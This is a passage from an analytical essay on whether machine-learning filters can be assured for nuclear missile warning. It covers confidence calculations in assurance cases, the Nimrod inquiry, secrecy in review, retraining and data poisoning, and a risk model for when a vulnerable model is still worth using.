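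Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both of these calculations, multiplying confidences and adding doubts, but no longer do for general use. The resulting confidence shrinks towards the top of any large case, however good the argument, and hardly depends on how the parts of the argument fit together. The calculations also don't account for the reason for having several claims. If testing and a separate analysis of the code both support the same conclusion, the second should increase confidence. In their example, doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence if the two methods fail independently. With only 90% confidence in that independence, overall confidence drops to 89.5%.

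Multiplying confidence figures is still right when every claim is needed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a promise to take a dangerous AI system offline within a week of a novel cyberattack. Someone had to detect the attack, revise the safety case and remove the system, and confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56% respectively. Multiplying the figures gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this calculation is exact, because each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The claims about the filter are also all necessary, so the owner can multiply the confidence in each, provided each estimate assumes that the other claims hold.

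Other critics object to the confidence figures themselves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and found that all could produce implausible results. For instance, averaging two claims held at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. An owner who averaged the six claims about the filter would get 87.5%, even if confidence that the threat model is complete were only 50%.

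Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody should calculate confidence in a case until its argument is sound, and that in a real case each of the ten parts would deserve less confidence than the whole. Under their rule, the original case for the filter would fail at the threat model, so nobody would calculate a confidence figure for it. They could calculate one for a narrower case, and it would be most useful for showing which doubt most needs further work.

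Counting resolved defeaters is no safer. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of how many identified defeaters the developer has resolved. A warning model could score 39 out of 40 even if the unresolved defeater is a deception that would fool it, and the score leaves out any deception the developer failed to identify.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

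People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved and may collect support for a conclusion they have already reached. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept this concern as valid because cases depend on human judgement and people are prone to confirmation bias.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had drawn up a safety case for it, which the Ministry team completed in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful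 safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

A warning centre could easily reason in the same way. If its filter labelled tracks correctly every day for years, its staff might come to see the assurance case as a formality, even though those years would be very weak evidence that the filter could withstand a deliberate attack.

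One reply to the criticism is to appoint independent challengers to try to break the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* page lists a recent example, in which a team from the British organisation Arcadia Impact reviewed Google DeepMind's published case that its language models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Another reply is to record every defeater so that nobody can drop it unnoticed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record of each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity.

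The Nimrod safety case had versions of both safeguards. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had approved the work without properly reading BAE's reports. The fire hazard was on record, but BAE had left it open, along with many others, and the Ministry team later rated it tolerable. So a challenger needs time, access and some reward for finding faults, and an open defeater has to block approval until a named official accepts the risk in writing.

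The owner can also test the reviewers. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, suggests giving them plausible but flawed material to see whether they notice the flaws, and asking them to defend the case without help from software. He also proposes that each decision-maker state in writing what they understand about the system and which doubts remain. An official who approved the filter would have to explain, for example, why the simulator is good enough.

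Bloomfield worries mainly that AI will make persuasive cases easy to produce. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using language models to review cases as well. An automated reviewer could raise far more objections than a small team of people, which would be useful for a warning model. But if similar models wrote and reviewed the case, they might miss the same flaws, and the officials in charge might understand less of the argument than if they had worked through it themselves.

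### What secrecy does to the review

Google DeepMind published its case, so Arcadia Impact could challenge it. The owner of a warning filter could not publish much. The Federation of American Scientists notes that realistic tests of AI for nuclear command may require highly sensitive military data. The case would be even more sensitive than the data, because an enemy could use its list of unresolved defeaters to look for weaknesses.

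Reviewers would therefore need security clearances. Few people would qualify, and many of them have probably worked for the same agencies and contractors. Secrecy may also divide the case among reviewers. An expert cleared to examine the filter might not be allowed to see the intelligence on foreign missiles, and an intelligence analyst might not know how classifiers fail. The argument depends on the link between the filter and the intelligence. Each reviewer could approve one half assuming that somebody else had checked the other, so at least one reviewer should have access to everything.

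The owner could still publish the top claim, the type of adversary it covers, who reviewed the case and when the approval expires. Publishing these details would give an enemy little help and would let a legislature see how broad the claim is, but it would not let outsiders judge the evidence. A public statement that independent experts had approved the filter would deserve limited trust, because such approval meant little for the Nimrod's safety case.

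### How retraining makes the case lapse

Most of the evidence in the case concerns one version of the filter. When the developer retrains it, the certificates, the verified rules and the red team's results no longer apply, because they describe the old version. Operators may also respond differently if the new version marks different tracks.

The developer will have to retrain the filter often. John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET that when other countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones, the company has to add them to the training scenarios. Albon reports that the Space Force is also preparing to field a new missile warning architecture, and the new satellites may measure the same launch differently. The assurance case would also become invalid if the developer left the filter unchanged, because its evidence would describe outdated missiles and satellites.

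Existing methods give limited help with this. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), AMLAS mainly covers development and does not fully address learning or adaptation in service. The international standard for assurance vocabulary, reissued in December 2025 (ISO 2025), excludes services operated and managed on an ongoing basis.

The developer can repeat the automated checks and attacks quickly, but the trial of operators takes two years. If the developer retrained the filter every three months, each version would be replaced long before its trial ended. The owner could reuse earlier trial results by arguing that operators respond to the label in the same way whichever version produced it, but that claim would need its own evidence.

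Retraining can also let an enemy corrupt the training data without breaking into any system. The filter learns from operational logs. If a state alters a test flight so that the centre records a real missile as a false alarm, the next version may learn from that record that such tracks are false. The same deception would then work better, and digital signatures on the data would not reveal it, because nobody had tampered with the file. The owner can reduce this risk by adding records of foreign launches, and of false alarms near known test sites, to the training data only after a second source has confirmed what each event was.

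Each approval should therefore state that it ends on a set date, or sooner if the model is retrained, a new satellite is introduced, or intelligence describes a missile outside the tested range. After that, the centre should stop using the filter's labels until the owner has renewed the case. This rule is workable only if operators can still handle the full load of tracks, so the monitoring claim has to hold even when the rest of the case has lapsed.

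## Whether vulnerability to attack disqualifies machine learning from warning

The owner of a warning model cannot show that it would withstand every deception a capable state might attempt. That alone need not rule out machine learning in missile warning, because an enemy can also deceive satellites, conventional software and human analysts, and no state has given up missile warning for that reason. A better test is whether adding a particular model makes the whole system more dangerous, which depends on the model's job and on how much it helps when nobody is attacking it.

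### What critics and supporters propose

Several prominent critics of AI in nuclear systems do not call for a ban. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, responds to a 2021 recommendation by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that AI assist with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. He writes that this advice "cannot be taken at face value". Developers have few nuclear launches to train a model on, people struggle to understand how it reaches its answers, and checking those answers may use up the time that automation saved. He asks for a thorough assessment of these uses rather than their exclusion.

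Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there may be "no better case for applying the precautionary principle" than AI in nuclear operations. Under that principle, anyone who wants to introduce something that could do irreversible harm should first show it is safe. But he wrote that "the goal is not to halt AI adoption", though he would accept outright prohibitions where studies found the combined effects too dangerous.

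Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, comes closest to allowing AI only where its errors cannot affect a launch decision. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) proposes that algorithms used in early warning stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". This would stop software from triggering a launch, but a false warning could still persuade a president to order one. To rule that out, a state would have to ensure that leaders received the same warning whether the model was right or wrong. A model that met this condition could save staff some work, but it could not improve the warning.

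Other analysts would allow AI under strict conditions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls for "the highest standards of validation, verification, and adversarial resilience". He also calls systems without transparency or outside scrutiny unacceptable risks in nuclear operations. Taken literally, this standard would exclude many classified models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026), in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, wants every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind.

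US Strategic Command is already committed to using AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the House in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. Later that year, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, Correll said the Pentagon was integrating AI and other technologies as it modernised its nuclear forces.

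The boldest argument for adoption is that present systems are worse, but supporters usually argue from the benefits they expect, without measuring how present systems fail. The 2021 commission hoped that AI could "potentially eliminate false detections". In his interview with ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire objected to a general ban because of the benefits he expects for early warning.

Official statements from other nuclear powers don't settle the question. In a report for the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Kimball quotes, Russia said human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons. Like the British, French and Chinese pledges of human control, this statement permits but doesn't require the use of a learned model to sort warning data.

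### The argument for a ban

The case for excluding machine learning can be set out in three steps:

1. A state should use a component in nuclear warning only if it has good reason to believe that a capable enemy could not make the component fail dangerously.
2. No available method gives a state that assurance about a learned model.
3. A state should therefore keep learned models out of nuclear warning.

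The claim that no method assures machine learning against deliberate attack is well supported, at least for physical deception. Researchers have broken most published defences that lacked a proof, and proofs cover only the inputs that somebody has specified.

The demand for assurance against any capable enemy is the weaker step in the argument, because warning systems have never met such a strict standard. Shanahan calls the standard of accuracy and reliability in nuclear operations "absolute", and Hays says that the US approach to the safety and control of nuclear weapons leaves no margin for error. Yet Hays also describes how the first American missile-warning radars, designed in the 1950s, relied on automatic processing to pick out possible missiles from cluttered signals, because the task was too hard for people working unaided. By the 1970s, software for the Defense Support Program satellites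 used infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter.

An enemy could try to deceive that software too, by making a plume look like the background or a harmless fire look like a plume. Analysts can also be deceived, and no one has a method for certifying that they can't be. Applied consistently, the first step would rule out every warning system ever built. Someone could accept that result and argue that no state should launch its weapons based on a warning. Kimball does want states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, but that objection to nuclear policy would apply with or without machine learning.

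A more defensible rule is that a state should add a component only if it has good reason to believe that doing so will not make the whole system more dangerous. Shanahan's precautionary principle fits this rule well, because it leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to add the model. Older components don't automatically meet this standard, since years of correct service are little evidence of whether an enemy could deceive them. But they will usually remain in use alongside the model, so their weaknesses don't justify adding new ones.

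### What a learned model could make worse

Tamburrini's main worry is that learned models make mistakes a person would easily avoid. Researchers have made image classifiers label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to alter the light on a stop sign, and a classifier took it for a 30 mph speed limit sign, although people could barely see the change. Mistakes like these are hard to predict, whereas an engineer can usually foresee how a written rule will fail. For example, a rule that ignores everything below a certain speed will miss a slow missile.

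If a rule fails predictably, a spy who steals it can see its weakness without searching for it. A developer can also make a small learned model more predictable by verifying how it responds to changes in speed or altitude. Tamburrini's objection therefore applies less to a filter that uses a few dozen measurements than to a large model that combines images, radar and intelligence reports.

Another concern is that a trick that fools one copy of a model will fool every copy, on every shift. Conventional software has the same weakness, so this is no reason to prefer it to machine learning. The concern does support keeping people involved, because different crew members may notice different things, though they have the same training and watch the same screens, which limits this protection.

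Players in one nuclear exercise discounted information from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources, although critics expect people to rely on AI too heavily. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, a table-top discussion of a simulated crisis run for the Institute for Security and Technology. It was unclear whether the players would have trusted the tools more if they had known them better, but the researchers thought distrust might fade as automated systems spread. A warning crew that used a filter every day would know it far better than the players knew their tools.

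Distrust would not make a model worth having either, because its benefits and its dangers both grow as people rely on it.

### How much vulnerability is too much

A simple calculation shows when an imperfect model is still worth using. Let *u* be the chance that a warning centre misses a real attack without the model. With the model, let *g* be the chance of a miss if the enemy has not found a way to beat it, and *h* the chance if the enemy has. If the enemy has beaten the model with probability *q*, the centre's overall chance of missing the attack is

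(1 − *q*)*g* + *qh*

The model makes a missed attack more likely when this is greater than *u*, which happens when

*q* > (*u* − *g*)/(*h* − *g*)

Suppose a centre misses 2% of attacks without a model. With one, its crews have more time for each remaining track and miss 1%, unless the enemy has beaten the model. The table shows how much vulnerability the centre could tolerate under each of three designs, using invented figures for the damage.

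| What a beaten model does to the enemy's missiles | Chance that crews then miss the attack | Highest tolerable chance that the enemy has beaten the model |
|---|---|---|
| Marks them as doubtful | 7% | 17% |
| Ranks them last | 50% | 2% |
| Hides them | 99% | 1% |

If analysts put the enemy's chance of success at 5%, the model that marks tracks would reduce the overall share of attacks missed from 2% to 1.3%. The model that hides tracks would raise it to about 6%. The two models could be equally easy to fool, so vulnerability alone does not determine whether a model should be used.

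The figure for *q* has to come from judgement, so a cautious owner should choose a design that would still be acceptable if *q* were much higher than expected. In one such design, the model could only show crews extra tracks that the older software had discarded. Even if the enemy beat this model, crews would still have every track they had before, though too many extra ones could distract them.

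The highest tolerable value of *q* depends on how much the model helps in ordinary use. If crews find missiles no better with the model than without it, *g* equals *u* and that value is zero. Any chance that an enemy could beat the model would then make missed attacks more likely, and the owner would need some other benefit to justify using the model.

### How good the evidence for the benefits is

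The best-documented benefit is a smaller workload for crews, but the evidence for it comes from the proof-of-concept study of Northrop's false-track filter. No public trial has measured whether crews using the filter find more missiles or report them sooner.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI could process large volumes of sensor data and so give leaders more time. A filter's contribution to this may be small at present. Suppose one operator spends a minute on each track and tracks arrive at random. The average wait before the operator gets to a new track is

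*ρs* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the time spent on each track and *ρ* is the share of the day the operator is busy. At the present rate of about 217 tracks a day, *ρ* is 0.15 and the wait is about five seconds. Cutting the load by 80%, as Northrop intends, would reduce it to about one second. Real tracks probably arrive in bursts, so the filter might save more than four seconds in practice, but most of the delay in confirming an intercontinental attack comes from waiting for the missiles to reach the radars' view. Software cannot shorten that.

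The case for a filter is stronger for future satellites with more sensitive sensors. If the number of false tracks rose tenfold, checking them at a minute each would take 36 hours of work a day. A filter that removed 80% would cut this to about seven hours. The centre could instead keep two operators on duty at all times, which would be cheap by the standards of nuclear forces and would add no new software for an enemy to attack. A filter would be more clearly worth having if there were too many tracks for any crew the centre could realistically staff.

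Agahi describes Northrop's software as a way to tell real launches from false alarms, but crews already dismiss false tracks every day, and most never become the kind of false alarm that worries presidents. A better classifier might have helped with the Soviet alarm of 1983, but not with the American ones of 1979 and 1980, because those did not begin with the sensors.

Agahi also suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. This could give a centre more confidence before the radars have detected anything, and it would help against natural false alarms. But the comparison would rely on the same infrared data as the original warning. If an enemy had copied a missile's signature, a good match would make the false warning more convincing before the centre had radar data to check it.

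Hays cites experiments in which the US Missile Defense Agency used AI to distinguish missile paths from clutter, but he reports no error rates. Better evidence may be classified. Tamburrini quotes the researcher John Borrie, who wrote in 2019 that the lack of declassified information makes it hard to weigh the pros and cons of AI in these systems. The public record therefore supports the claim that AI saves labour, but the claims that it makes warning better or faster are plausible but undemonstrated. Under the precautionary principle, a government without stronger classified evidence should not accept much added risk for the sake of these possible improvements in warning.

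### Which error is worse

Trials with simulated tracks could settle some disputed questions, such as how much crews rely on a label and whether a filter helps them find missiles, but not how bad it is to miss an attack compared with believing a false alarm.

Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and a filter raises the chance of missing it by five percentage points. The filter would cause five missed attacks in 100,000 years. Suppose it also halves the yearly chance that leaders act on a false alarm, from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. Over the same period, that would prevent leaders from acting on ten false alarms. People who agree on these numbers should want the filter if they consider the two errors equally bad, but should reject it if they consider missing an attack more than twice as bad as acting on a false alarm.

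There is a good argument that acting on a false alarm is worse than missing an attack, because it could start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. If the centre misses an attack, the missiles are already coming, and the country loses the chance to respond before they land. Ballistic missile submarines, which Shanahan counts among the forces most likely to survive a first strike, could still retaliate. But an enemy that believed it could hide an attack might be more willing to launch one, so a weakness in the filter could make an attack more likely as well as harder to detect.

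The balance also depends on policy. A country that relies on launch under attack greatly needs early warning, and could lose its land-based missiles if it missed an attack. A few lost minutes would matter much less under the change in posture that Kimball recommends. The country could also do without a risky model more easily, because crews would have more time to sort tracks by hand.

Analysts also disagree about what a faster system is for. Hays wants modernisation to put resilience ahead of speed. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Cotton's aim of accelerating decisions could conflict with both views. If AI saves a minute, the technology does not determine whether a president can use that minute to think or officials expect an answer a minute sooner.

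### What counts as being in warning

Some of the dispute comes from different definitions of nuclear command, control and communications. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its systems for these functions. Hays counts detection and warning among them. Under that definition Shanahan's statement is hard to accept, because Northrop had been working on its filter for years, and in September 2025 the Space Force accepted warning software whose developer advertised machine learning throughout.

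The more recent accounts differ in the same way. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems. Both could be right, since a low-priority project can still produce working software.

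The term "AI" is similarly ambiguous. Wehsener and colleagues say that states have used various AI techniques in nuclear command systems since the Cold War, which is true if the term includes rules written by programmers. A ban on AI in that sense would cover software that warning centres have depended on for decades. A narrower ban, on learned models that make the final assessment of an attack, would still allow Northrop's filter.

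Definitions also affect what people think they are ruling out. In a September 2026 speech, published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan said that the most serious risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over weapons. A government that banned learned models from its warning centre could still receive their mistakes in an intelligence report, like the one about the Chinese ship.

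Rules would be clearer if they named a model's job instead of the system it belongs to. Hays's list of risk levels comes close to this. He rates monitoring the health of early-warning sensors as low risk, sorting or prioritising information in command centres as medium risk, and threat assessments by opaque or unverified models that drive launch-on-warning decisions as high risk.

By that scheme, Northrop's filter is probably medium risk, since it influences which tracks get attention but hides none of them. Its vulnerability justifies limiting what its labels can do and demanding proof that it helps crews, but not banning it. The planned Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine is harder to place because the Defense Innovation Unit wants it to work both with an analyst making every decision and in fully automated workflows. If a government used it for fully automated nuclear warning, a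 single deception could produce an alert that no person had checked. The lack of assurance against attack is reason enough to exclude a learned model from that job.
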